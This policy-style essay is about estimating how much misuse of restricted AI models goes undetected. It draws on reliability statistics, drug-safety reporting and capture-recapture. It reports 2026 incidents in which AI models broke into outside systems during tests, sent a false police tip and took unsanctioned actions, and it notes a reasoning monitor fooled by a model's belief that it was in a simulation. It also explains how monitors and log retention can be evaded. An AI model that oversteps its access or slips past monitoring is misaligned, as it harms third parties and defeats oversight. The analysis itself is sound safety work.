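By the same formula, after 18,000 organisation-days without known harm from the restricted model, there is an even chance of another 18,000 without any. It would take 200 organisations 90 days to accumulate that much use, but 20,000 organisations would do so in less than 22 hours.

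### What other evidence can add

Almost nobody starts out completely ignorant, though, and a developer can fairly claim to know a lot about its model before customers use it. Littlewood and Strigini agree that prior evidence should count and show how to include it. In the simplest version of their formula, an observer initially gives the program an even chance of running for *b* hours without failing. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the observer gives it an even chance of running for another *b* + *t*₀ hours.

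The observer's prior belief and the test time, both measured in hours, add together, so the larger one dominates the total. If the goal is a million hours and there is time to test for only a thousand, the observer must already believe in the other 999,000 before testing begins.

Suppose the developer of the restricted model also has a long record from an earlier model, equivalent to a million organisation-days of quiet use. With the 18,000 new ones, the total is 1,018,000, and the upper bound for 20,000 organisations falls from 1,200 events a year to about 22. The 90 quiet days contributed less than 2% of that evidence. The rest came from the earlier model's record, and counting it assumes that the new model will be about as safe in use as the old one, which the developer did not believe when it restricted the new model.

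A developer that has widened access several times without trouble might also cite that record as evidence that its methods work. Littlewood and Strigini have a formula for this too. If nothing is known beforehand, the chance that the next attempt succeeds after *n* successes in *n* attempts is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Seven harmless widenings in a row would give 8/9, which leaves about an 11% chance that the eighth does harm. They think even this is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the new case is like the old ones.

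Evidence about what a model *can* do is more helpful. If good tests show that a model can't write a working exploit, or that a free public tool does it equally well, the developer has reason to expect little added harm, regardless of how long the model has been used without known harm. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) makes a similar point about software. Careful design and proof are mainly evidence that a program has no faults at all, and Littlewood and Strigini think engineers should treat this separately from evidence that it fails at some low rate.

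They found that their original message still held after twenty years. Cheap computing had made much longer tests possible, but then other doubts mattered more, such as whether the test equipment could be trusted. They also deny having proposed a fixed limit on what anyone can prove, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Where a requirement lies beyond that limit, they would treat the decision to go ahead as a political one about acceptable risk, rather than stretch the technical evidence to cover it. This seems right for AI models too. If a developer can't show that a catastrophe is rarer than once a century, it should say so, and whoever makes the decision should openly accept or refuse the risk.

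Another option is to need less reliability. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 1993 that, under British guidance for nuclear plants, engineers should never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Plants therefore needed other protection that would work when the software failed. The equivalent for a restricted model is to assume that attackers will sometimes get what they want from it, and to make sure, for example, that a hospital can restore its records when they do.

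### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

A count of harmful events doesn't distinguish a near miss from a perfectly safe answer. Several recent papers describe attempts to capture that difference.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply on the thousandth. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore give each test prompt a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), where *p* is the probability that the model will respond harmfully, even if it never does so in the test. Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share scoring above a given ψ tends to fall in a straight line as ψ rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to estimate how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set is to produce a harmful response.

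The paper tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When it used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Such forecasts are far more informative than a count of zero in 900. But the small and large sets came from the same source, and the paper doesn't cover attackers who change their prompts in response to the model, which are the attackers restricted access is meant to stop.

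Later work has reduced the number of samples the method needs and exposed some of its weaknesses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that asking once can be very misleading. When they took only the most likely response from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with public weights, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. To need fewer samples, they built a deliberately unsafe version of each model, collected its answers, and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to give it. This let them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for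 one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another.

The forecasts can also fail when real use contains something the test lacks. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a model that wrongly complies with one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion prompts in real use would contain about a hundred. When Schwarzer and Niekum applied the line-fitting method to real prompts marked as toxic, it underestimated the worst risk for all eleven models they tried. They argue that no forecasting method can fix this if a model's behaviour on common prompts reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones. Their solution is to retrain the model so that its worst failures are easier to predict.

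OpenAI has tested forecasts of a model's behaviour against what happened after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. Their predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for a type of cheating called calculator hacking, which they predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies and later found in 35.2. On the measure they had chosen in advance, the method did no better overall than assuming the old model's rates would continue, but it did better for most behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

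Developers of restricted models should copy the practice of recording a forecast before release and then publishing how far off it was. The forecasts themselves are less relevant to decisions about widening access, because they concern how the model behaves with ordinary ChatGPT users. The study left out business accounts, the API and OpenAI's coding tool, where much serious hacking would probably take place.

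### Whether a vetted group's record applies to the public

Everything so far assumes that the new users will behave like the old ones. That is reasonable if a developer expands access from 200 hospitals to 400 similar ones, but not if it opens access to anyone with a credit card, because vetting is meant to select users who differ from the general public.

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 members of the public who wanted the model would use it to attack someone, and that vetting keeps out 99% of those people. Only about 1 in 100,000 vetted users would then be an attacker. A group of 200 vetted users would almost certainly contain none, even if the public were ten times as dangerous. The developer should expect no known attacks from the group in either case, so their absence can't help show which case is true. Kaur makes the general point that a clean result limits the harm rate only in the population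 tested, and sets no limit on the rate in another population without an assumption that links the two.

Some evidence from restricted use does apply to wider access. A model can do damage even when its user means no harm, for example by deleting files or attacking a system outside the agreed test. Vetted security teams may find these accidents faster than the public would, because they give the model risky work every day.

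Vetted organisations aren't independent trials either. An organisation that behaves well on Monday will probably behave well on Tuesday, so 90 days of one bank's use is much less informative than one day each from 90 banks. A standard correction, which Kaur applies to test prompts that resemble each other, divides the number of trials by:

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of trials in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. With 90 days per organisation and a modest correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 9.9, so the 18,000 organisation-days count as only about 1,800 independent ones. The worst case for 20,000 organisations rises from 1,200 events a year to about 12,000, even if every event is detected. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation. A developer that doesn't want to guess the correlation can count organisations instead of days. Finding no harmful organisations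 among 200 gives an upper bound of 1.5%, or 300 out of 20,000.

Outsiders spent 1,000 hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. By that reasoning, the number of trials depends on how many people took part rather than how many hours they spent. If 50 people had each spent 20 hours without success, there would be 50 trials, and the upper bound on a similar person's chance of success would be about 6%. If 1,000 such people tried once the model was public, up to 60 might succeed, and the first to do so could tell everyone else how.

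The chance of an event isn't constant either, because attackers adapt. Someone who has found a weakness in the safeguards may wait to exploit it while access is narrow and each account gets close attention.

The model also changes while the record accumulates. Hawley reports in *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its Most Powerful Public AI Model Yet* that Mythos 5 went first to the existing users of Mythos Preview on June 9, nine weeks after Preview's launch. Even if every partner had used Preview daily from the day it joined, the total by then would have been only about 4,200 organisation-days. If no harm had been recorded in that time, the upper bound on the rate of harm would be one event per 1,400 organisation-days, for a model that was already being replaced.

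Smaller changes raise the same problem. Littlewood and Strigini point out that fixing a fault can introduce a new one, and that the only way to be confident it hasn't is to run the program for a long time afterwards without the fix causing trouble. So when a developer retrains a classifier to stop a jailbreak, part of the earlier period without known harm no longer counts as evidence. The developer can keep some of that evidence by rerunning old attacks and a sample of old requests through the new version, but this won't reveal weaknesses that only the new version has.

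### How drugs move from prescription to open sale

Drug regulators face a similar decision when a company wants to sell a prescription drug over the counter. Until then, doctors have chosen which patients get the drug, but after the switch anyone can buy it. The US FDA often asks for new studies before allowing this, even if the drug has been in use for decades. Some test whether ordinary people understand the label, and others test whether people can correctly decide if the drug is suitable for them. In an actual-use trial, people get the drug without a doctor's supervision, and researchers record what they do with it.

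Lovastatin, a cholesterol drug, went on sale by prescription in the US in 1987. Its maker, Merck, later tried three times to get permission to sell it over the counter, and failed for the last time in 2008. Doctors had plenty of experience with the drug by then, but the application failed because too many people in Merck's studies misjudged whether they should take it.

The FDA approved Opill, a contraceptive pill, for sale without a prescription in 2023, fifty years after it first approved the active ingredient for prescription use. Opill's actual-use trial was flawed because many participants reported taking more pills than they had received. A developer that asks users what they did with a model should expect their answers to be at least as unreliable, since some users will have a reason to lie.

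An AI developer could run its own version of an actual-use trial by giving 5,000 randomly chosen ordinary accounts the restricted ability for 90 days and reviewing their use closely. This would be much better evidence about the public than another year of use by banks. It would show how often curious or careless people misuse the ability, and whether warnings and usage rules have any effect on them.

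But by the rule of three, if the developer finds no misuse among the 5,000, up to 0.06% of accounts might still misuse the ability, which is 6,000 accounts out of 10 million. The trial would also miss most organised attackers. A criminal group with one account among 10 million has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being picked, whereas after a public release it can sign up. People in a drug trial don't usually hide what they plan to do with the drug, so the FDA's studies offer no good solution to this problem.

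### The unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

Unvetted people may also gain access to a restricted model. Urwin (2026), in *What Is Claude Mythos and Why Is Anthropic Restricting Access?*, relays Bloomberg's report that outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview on its launch day. They belonged to a private group on the chat service Discord, and used one member's credentials as an Anthropic contractor, along with internet sleuthing tools, to find the model in an outside vendor's systems. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating and had no evidence that the access went beyond the vendor's environment or affected Anthropic's own systems.

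There was no known attack, so a developer that counts only attacks could still report no events, while one that counts failures of the access controls would have recorded an event on the first day. Developers should therefore define what counts as an event before they start counting.

The leak came through a contractor and a vendor, so stricter checks on the 50 partners would not have prevented it. Each organisation with access brings its own staff, contractors and suppliers, so each widening increases the number of people who might leak a password. If each organisation had a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, a developer with 50 organisations would have about a 40% annual chance of at least one leak. With 200 organisations the chance would be 87%, and with 20,000 the developer would expect 200 leaks a year.

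The intrusion also makes any rate calculated from the early record less reliable. Some of the model's use in April came from people Anthropic hadn't approved, and nobody has published how much. The public learned about this group from a news report, and the record would not include a group that kept its access secret.

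## How much misuse goes unseen or unreported

The calculations in the previous section depended on detection sensitivity, the share of harmful events that come to light. They used illustrative values, such as one half and one tenth, because developers of restricted models have not published measured ones. Researchers have measured the equivalent share for drugs many times, and it is usually low.

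### How many drug reactions doctors report

*Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. The studies found drug reactions by a more thorough method, such as reading hospital records, and compared them with those reported to the spontaneous reporting system. In the median study, 94% of the reactions were unreported.

Under-reporting in the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. At 82%, each report represents five or six reactions, and at 98% it represents 50. No standard factor can therefore convert a count of reports into a count of reactions, and it would be a mistake to apply the 94% figure to AI. The method is still worth using for AI. A developer can search one sample of use very thoroughly, then check how much of what it found the routine system had already caught.

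Even serious drug reactions often go unreported. In general practice, the median share that went unreported was 80% for the more serious reactions, compared with 95% for all reactions. In hospitals, about 95% of serious reactions went unreported.

*Determinants of Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (López-González, Herdeiro and Figueiras, 2009) reviewed 45 studies of why health professionals don't report adverse reactions to drugs. In nearly all the studies, some professionals thought only severe reactions needed reporting. About three quarters found a lack of time or interest, and almost as many found a fear of looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion. In two thirds, some doctors thought a single case would add nothing, or felt unable to tell whether the drug had caused the reaction. In just under half, some doctors assumed that any drug on the market was safe.

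Most of these reasons would also stop a hacked company from contacting an AI developer. Its engineers have a network to repair and may assume that the developer already knows. They can also rarely tell whether a model wrote the attacker's code, whereas a doctor knows which drugs the patient takes. Outside reports of AI misuse therefore probably capture an even smaller share of cases than drug reports do, and developers have to look for the rest in their own logs.

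### Why the reports that arrive are a skewed sample

The number of reports about a drug can rise or fall for reasons that have little to do with how often it does harm. In 1984 J. C. P. Weber noticed that British reports about a group of anti-inflammatory drugs rose until about the end of their second year on sale and then fell. One explanation is that doctors watch new drugs closely and then lose interest. If this "Weber effect" held for AI, jailbreak reports would peak soon after a launch and then fall as people lost interest, and a developer could wrongly credit the fall to better safeguards.

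The effect may not be general, however. In *The Weber Effect and the United States Food and Drug Administration's Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)*, Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues (2014) examined 62 drugs that the FDA had approved between 2006 and 2010 and found that most did not follow Weber's pattern. In a second study that year, Hoffman's group found that FDA safety alerts had not caused a surge in reports for most of the drugs concerned.

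Publicity can still greatly increase reporting in particular cases. *Thyroxine: Anatomy of a Health Scare* (Faasse, Cundy and Petrie, 2009) describes a brand of thyroid tablet that had drawn 14 reports in New Zealand in 30 years. The maker then changed the inactive ingredients but kept the active ingredient the same. Newspapers and television covered patients' complaints, and more than 1,400 reports arrived in 18 months.

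Lawsuits can also distort reporting. In *Alleged Isotretinoin-Associated Inflammatory Bowel Disease*, Stobaugh, Deepak and Ehrenpreis (2013) examined 2,214 reports to the FDA that linked an acne drug to bowel disease. Lawyers had sent 88% of them, compared with under 4% of reports for all drugs.

Duplicate reports inflate the count further, because a patient, a doctor and a drug company may each report the same case. AI developers could overcount in the same way if hundreds of people reported a jailbreak they had all copied from one post, or if one criminal group ran thirty accounts that looked like separate misusers.

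These biases are a reason to distrust raw counts, and regulators usually compare a drug's reports with those for other drugs instead. A developer could also record what prompted each report, such as a news story or a bounty deadline. This could help explain, for example, why reports tripled in the week a newspaper described a jailbreak.

### What classifiers and logs can catch

A real-time classifier, in principle, checks every request as it arrives. It can fail to recognise a harmful request, or pass a harmful task that is split into harmless-looking pieces. It also misses any traffic that bypasses it.

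The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a large gap of this last kind, which Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms it uses to collect human feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access through these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges to reviewers. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many of those vendors had no screening that would have stopped someone seeking help with a weapon.

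Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people had typed during those months, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the models. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful were potentially dual use.

That is fairly reassuring about the contractors, though how reassuring depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 would miss. It is less reassuring about monitoring in general. A classifier that catches 99% of the harmful requests it checks will catch only about half of all harmful requests if half of them bypass it. Anthropic did not consider these platforms as a source of risk in its February risk report, and it now thinks it more likely that it has other similar gaps.

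Later analysis of logs can find misuse that no single request reveals. One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, where an attacker submits the same request hundreds of times with small changes until one version gets through. Espionage and extortion campaigns may also be recognisable only when an analyst compares many sessions. For less obvious patterns, Anthropic built Clio, a tool that groups similar conversations and labels each group. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) notes that Clio is meant to find uses nobody had anticipated. Such a tool should work well for finding a new habit shared by thousands of users, but it will probably do worse at finding one careful attacker whose sessions resemble a security engineer's.

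### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

Analysts can only review logs that were stored. Before June 2026, some of Anthropic's business customers had zero-retention contracts, under which the company did not store their prompts or the model's answers. Since June 9, Anthropic has required 30 days of retention for Mythos-class models on every platform that offers them, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. It then deletes the data automatically unless its systems have flagged the conversation or the law requires keeping it. Staff cannot read conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read flagged ones, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

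Thirty days of logs are enough to catch a burst of hundreds of similar prompts, but they are much less useful against a patient attacker. Someone who sends one revealing request a week will have only four or five in the logs at any time.

Zero data retention leaves a provider with even less evidence of misuse to examine. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's existing safety checks for such customers evaluate each interaction individually. The checks can therefore stop an openly dangerous request but cannot connect it with earlier requests.

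Many banks, hospitals and law firms can't easily let a supplier hold their data, so Anthropic and OpenAI have been building systems that let the customer keep the logs while software searches them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes software that checks a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. The software sends any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate, and nobody at Anthropic has to review them. OpenAI's version also sends OpenAI the type and severity of the suspected activity so that it can act against an account, but OpenAI's staff can't read the content unless the customer shares it.

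These systems might detect as much misuse as ordinary log review does, because the automated analysis looks across sessions in both. But they give the developer less evidence for deciding whether to widen access. If a flag goes only to the customer, the developer may never learn whether it was an attack or a false positive. And if the customer's own managers are misusing the model, the flag goes to the wrong people. That risk is small with a large bank but greater with a five-person security firm.

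Contracts could easily fix part of this problem by requiring customers to report each month how many flags they received, how many they investigated, and how many turned out to be real misuse. These counts would not reveal a client's data.

The arrangements also overlap in time. Anthropic said that eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention until the new system was ready, and described a rollout in phases from autumn 2026. Months without known misuse are much weaker evidence about customers on zero retention than about customers whose logs someone can search, so a developer should count exposure separately for each group.

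### Threat reports, bounties and complaints

Developers publicly report some of the misuse they find. In a September threat report, Anthropic (2026) described cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and tried to measure uplift by how much AI had increased each attacker's speed, scale and depth. According to WDBO, the misusers included spyware vendors, state-sponsored propagandists and people who had sought help with research that could have led to biological weapons.

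Reports like this are good evidence of how people misuse models but poor evidence of how often they do, because the company chooses which cases to include and can include only those it noticed. The cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, so they are also a limited guide to misuse of the more restricted Mythos class.

Jailbreak bounties and disclosure programmes reveal weaknesses rather than actual misuse. The reports usually come from people who mean no harm, and criminals may or may not have used the same weaknesses. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report a jailbreak. For biological and chemical weapons, both required researchers to join a programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement, which could stop them from warning other developers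 whose models had the same weakness. Each company also graded the severity of the reports it received. Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks let anyone submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement and publish after coordinating the timing, but it did not pay for reports.

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google took reports through buttons inside its products, but senders could not describe a method and received no acknowledgement. SpaceXAI provided an email address. Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to that address in October 2025, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

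Gleave runs an organisation that tests models for developers, and he and Barton-Cooper want a better-funded system for such testers. But their account of the incentives is convincing. They cite legal scholars who warned that a developer may avoid documenting a risk because a court could later use the record to establish negligence. The developer is like the doctor who fears a lawsuit, except that the developer also runs the reporting system.

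One proposal is for an independent clearing house that would collect jailbreak reports, grade them by a common standard and notify every affected company. It would also publish how many jailbreaks it received and how long each fix took. Software security has had a similar coordinator since 1988. The clearing house would give outsiders their first comparable figures on weaknesses, but nobody could calculate a misuse rate from them.

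Ordinary users notice other problems. Dai and colleagues recall the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse conspiracy theories. OpenAI's own tests had not caught the problem, but people complained online, and OpenAI reversed the change about a week later. The complaints spread easily on social media because the problem affected almost everyone and made for funny screenshots. Complaints about a dull failure that affects only a few users would not spread as easily. Dai and colleagues therefore want structured systems in which anyone affected by an AI product can file a report and an administrator looks for patterns, as VAERS does for vaccines. They knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use.

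Such a system would help with harm that a user or a victim can recognise, but it would rarely catch deliberate misuse.

Public incident databases depend mostly on the press. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, and the OECD's monitor collects headlines from around the world. Dai and colleagues point out that these collections cover every kind of deployed AI, and that researchers can calculate little more from them than the approximate frequency of news events. The databases can show that a type of harm exists, but if the entries for one model fell by half, the cause could as easily be declining press interest as better safeguards.

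### What the law makes developers report

Some incidents now trigger a legal duty. The table gives the main rules for developers of the most capable models.

| Rule | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, or from loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
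| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours |
| The EU's AI Act, for models with systemic risk | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code specifies 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

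Under the EU code, developers have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. So if a criminal used a hosted model to attack a hospital and one patient died, the developer would probably not have to report it in California, but might have to in the EU, where a single death can be enough. American drug companies also have 15 days to report, but they must report any serious and unexpected reaction, including one that puts a single patient in hospital.

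Bommasani and colleagues advised California to set reporting thresholds according to a policy's purpose and to adjust them over time. A threshold of 50 casualties suits a law about catastrophes but is far too high for a system meant to show whether access to a restricted model is causing harm, because nearly all the warnings would be smaller events.

The deadlines also start only when the developer learns of an incident, so they don't limit how long an incident can go undiscovered. A company that monitors less will discover less and have less to report, which is the opposite of what the laws are for. Requiring developers to measure how much they miss would remove some of that advantage.

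### How long the 2026 incidents went unnoticed

Several disclosures by Anthropic in 2026 provide rare evidence of how long incidents go undiscovered. Most of the disclosures concern accidents rather than misuse, in which a Claude model acted on real systems during a test.

| Event | When it happened | How it came to light | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model broke into outside systems during a cybersecurity test | January 2026 | Anthropic found it in August while gathering records for an outside investigator | 7 months |
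| Models broke into three organisations' systems during similar tests | April 2026 onwards | Anthropic searched its records in July after OpenAI disclosed an incident | Up to 3 months |
| A model sent a false tip to a police website | July 18, 2026 | Anthropic found it and told the police on October 7 | 2 months to discovery, 81 days to notification |
| Contractors used models outside their assigned work | Spring 2026 | Someone outside the company tipped off Anthropic in April | Several weeks |

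*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic found all three incidents within a day of starting to look. The information had been in its records for up to three months, but nobody had searched them. Members of Congress criticised this delay in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, and noted that the review began two days after OpenAI's disclosure.

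Anthropic at first reached two of the three affected organisations, and they had not detected the intrusion either. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police learned of the false tip only from Anthropic. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. The spam filter had prevented any harm, but it had also kept detectives from seeing the tip and complaining, so a recipient's good defences can make a model look safer than it is.

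The first search was also incomplete. It covered about 141,000 test runs but missed another set with internet access, which included the January incident. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and had Claude review those. The scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. That is much better evidence than the first search provided, although Anthropic reported in October that Claude models had also taken many less severe unintended actions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that submitted forms on real websites or worked around restrictions on data, and calls the effects minimal.

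A measured rate depends heavily on which runs are counted. The first search found 6 runs with an intrusion among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Britain's AI Security Institute saw Claude Mythos 5 take unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, about 21%. The institute had deliberately left internet access on and counted a broader range of actions, so the gap doesn't measure what Anthropic missed. But it suggests that a rate may be very low mostly because it includes many runs in which nothing could have gone wrong.

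Intrusions should be caught more often in customers' traffic than they were in these tests, because the tested models ran without the classifiers that Anthropic puts on its public products. Anthropic says those classifiers would have blocked the intrusions. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a new classifier that stops a model and alerts a person when the model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. However, the test intrusions were easier to detect in one respect, because Anthropic had full records and the models, unlike a human attacker, did not try to hide what they did.

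The delays also matter because logs may be deleted before anyone searches them. If the four intrusions had happened in customer sessions under a 30-day retention rule, and no automated system had flagged them at the time, Anthropic would have deleted the records of the January case about six months before it thought to look. Most or all of the April evidence would have been deleted too. A developer that keeps logs for 30 days therefore needs to search them thoroughly within that time, because it can't apply a better search method later to logs it no longer has.

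It isn't clear that any reporting law would have helped. Based on the published facts, none of these incidents seems to meet California's definition, since they injured nobody and Anthropic found no attempt to evade its oversight. Even under a broader definition, the reporting period would have begun only in July or August.

### Planting known test cases

A developer can directly measure what share of misuse its monitoring catches by planting some. Testers open accounts that look like ordinary customers' and try to use the model to attack dummy targets. The staff who review alerts don't know which accounts are planted. The developer then counts how many of the planted cases were caught.

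Suppose a developer plants 200 test cases of misuse and its monitoring catches 120. The estimated sensitivity is 60%, with a 95% margin of error of about 7 percentage points. If the monitoring also caught 30 real cases in that period, the real total was probably about 50.

Planting test cases gives a reliable estimate of the monitoring's sensitivity only if they are as hard to catch as real misuse. Suppose the monitoring caught 95 of 100 crude planted cases and 25 of 100 skilful ones, for an overall sensitivity of 60%. If nine in ten real attackers are skilful, the true sensitivity is 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 25%, or 32%, and 30 known cases imply about 94 in all. Testers tend to plant attacks they already know how to recognise, so the method will usually overstate sensitivity. Developers should report results separately for each type of attack and let some outsiders design cases without seeing how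 the monitoring works.

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught them. The classifiers on Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth, and a safeguard in its coding product would have blocked two. A new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning also caught two. It missed the most serious one because the model had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this. That miss is useful evidence of how monitoring can fail, but three cases are far too few to estimate a detection rate. Catching two of three is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%.

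Planted cases can also test the channels outsiders use to report problems. A researcher could send each developer a genuine but already fixed jailbreak and time the response. One channel failed an unplanned test of this kind when Barton-Cooper's email went unanswered.

### Comparing two lists of abusive accounts

The other method, capture-recapture, needs no planted cases. Ecologists use it to estimate how many fish there are. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

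Suppose a developer's monitoring finds 40 abusive accounts in a quarter. Reports from outsiders identify 25, and 5 accounts are on both lists. The outside list acts as the second catch. Monitoring had found 5 of those 25 accounts, or 20%. If it also found 20% of all abusive accounts, its 40 must be a fifth of the total, which makes 200:

total ≈ (40 × 25) / 5 = 200

The two lists together contain 40 + 25 − 5 = 60 different accounts, so the developer knows of 60 out of about 200 and has missed about 140. With the earlier correction to the rule of three, this detection sensitivity of 30% would more than triple the upper bound on harm, compared with the bound if every event were detected.

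The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an account found by monitoring is as likely as any other to appear in an outside report. But careless attackers are probably easier for both monitoring and outsiders to find, which increases the overlap between the lists and makes the estimate too low. If there were another 1,000 abusive accounts hidden so well that neither could find them, the figures would still be 40, 25 and 5, and the estimate would still be 200.

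The developer's procedures can make the estimate too high or too low. If the developer investigates every outside report and counts the accounts it confirms as found by its own monitoring, it inflates the overlap and underestimates the total. If it closes an account as soon as monitoring flags it, outsiders have less time to notice and report that account, so the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high. The same happens if outsiders report a criminal group under one name and the developer lists it under another. To limit these errors, the developer should record which source found each account first and whether the other found it independently.

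The estimate is also unstable when the overlap is small. With 3 shared accounts instead of 5, it would be about 333, and with 8 it would be 125. A third list, such as accounts named by police or by other AI companies, would help show whether some kinds of account tend to appear on every list, but it would not help with accounts that appear on none.

The shared blind spot seems the most likely of these errors for serious misuse, because a skilled attacker tries to avoid being noticed by anyone. A developer with the figures above should therefore treat 200 as closer to a minimum than a best guess, and assume that it detects at most about 30% of abusive accounts unless planted cases give it good reason to think otherwise.

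## When a cluster of reports should count as a warning

A developer that sees only some of the misuse of its model can still learn from changes in what it sees. If twelve reports of stolen passwords arrive in one month, the developer has to decide whether the model caused them or twelve is normal for a month. Drug regulators routinely screen their databases for such clusters, and their basic method works even when nobody knows how many people took the drug.

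### Comparing one model's reports with the rest

Regulators use disproportionality analysis to check whether a kind of harm makes up a larger share of the reports on one product than of the reports on all the others. In an invented example, a shared database holds 400 reports on a restricted AI model and 6,000 on other models. Some of the reports concern credential theft, which means stealing passwords and login keys.

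| | Credential theft | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted model | 12 (*a*) | 388 (*b*) | 400 |
| Other models | 30 (*c*) | 5,970 (*d*) | 6,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio, or PRR, divides theft's share of the first row by its share of the second:

PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c* / (*c* + *d*)] = 3% ÷ 0.5% = 6

The reporting odds ratio uses odds instead of shares, and gives nearly the same answer when the harm is a small part of all reports:

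ROR = (*a* / *b*) ÷ (*c* / *d*) = (12 / 388) ÷ (30 / 5,970) ≈ 6.2

The usual screen, proposed by Stephen Evans and colleagues in 2001, flags a cluster if the PRR is at least 2, there are at least 3 cases, and chi-squared is at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the four counts are from what they would be if theft made up the same share of both rows. Chance alone would produce a value of at least 4 slightly under 5% of the time. In the example it is about 32, after the standard correction for small counts, so the twelve reports deserve an investigation. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) also gives a second common rule, which requires the lower end of the ratio's 95% confidence interval to be above 1. The example meets this rule too, since the interval for the PRR runs from about 3.1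 to 11.6.

Either rule will raise false alarms if people apply it to enough combinations. Suling and Pigeot (2012) point out in *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* that a database with 15,000 drugs and 15,000 reactions produces 225 million of these tables. Twenty AI models and 50 kinds of harm would produce only 1,000, but if each table had a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, people would still have about 25 false alarms to investigate.

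### Shrinkage when reports are few

Both ratios are unreliable when there are few reports. If a model has one report of some harm when 0.02 were expected, the ratio of observed to expected reports is 50. Fifty reports where one was expected also give a ratio of 50, but they are far better evidence.

Shrinkage methods deal with this by pulling a ratio towards 1, and they pull hardest when there is little data. The World Health Organization's database uses the information component, or IC:

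IC = log₂(observed / expected)

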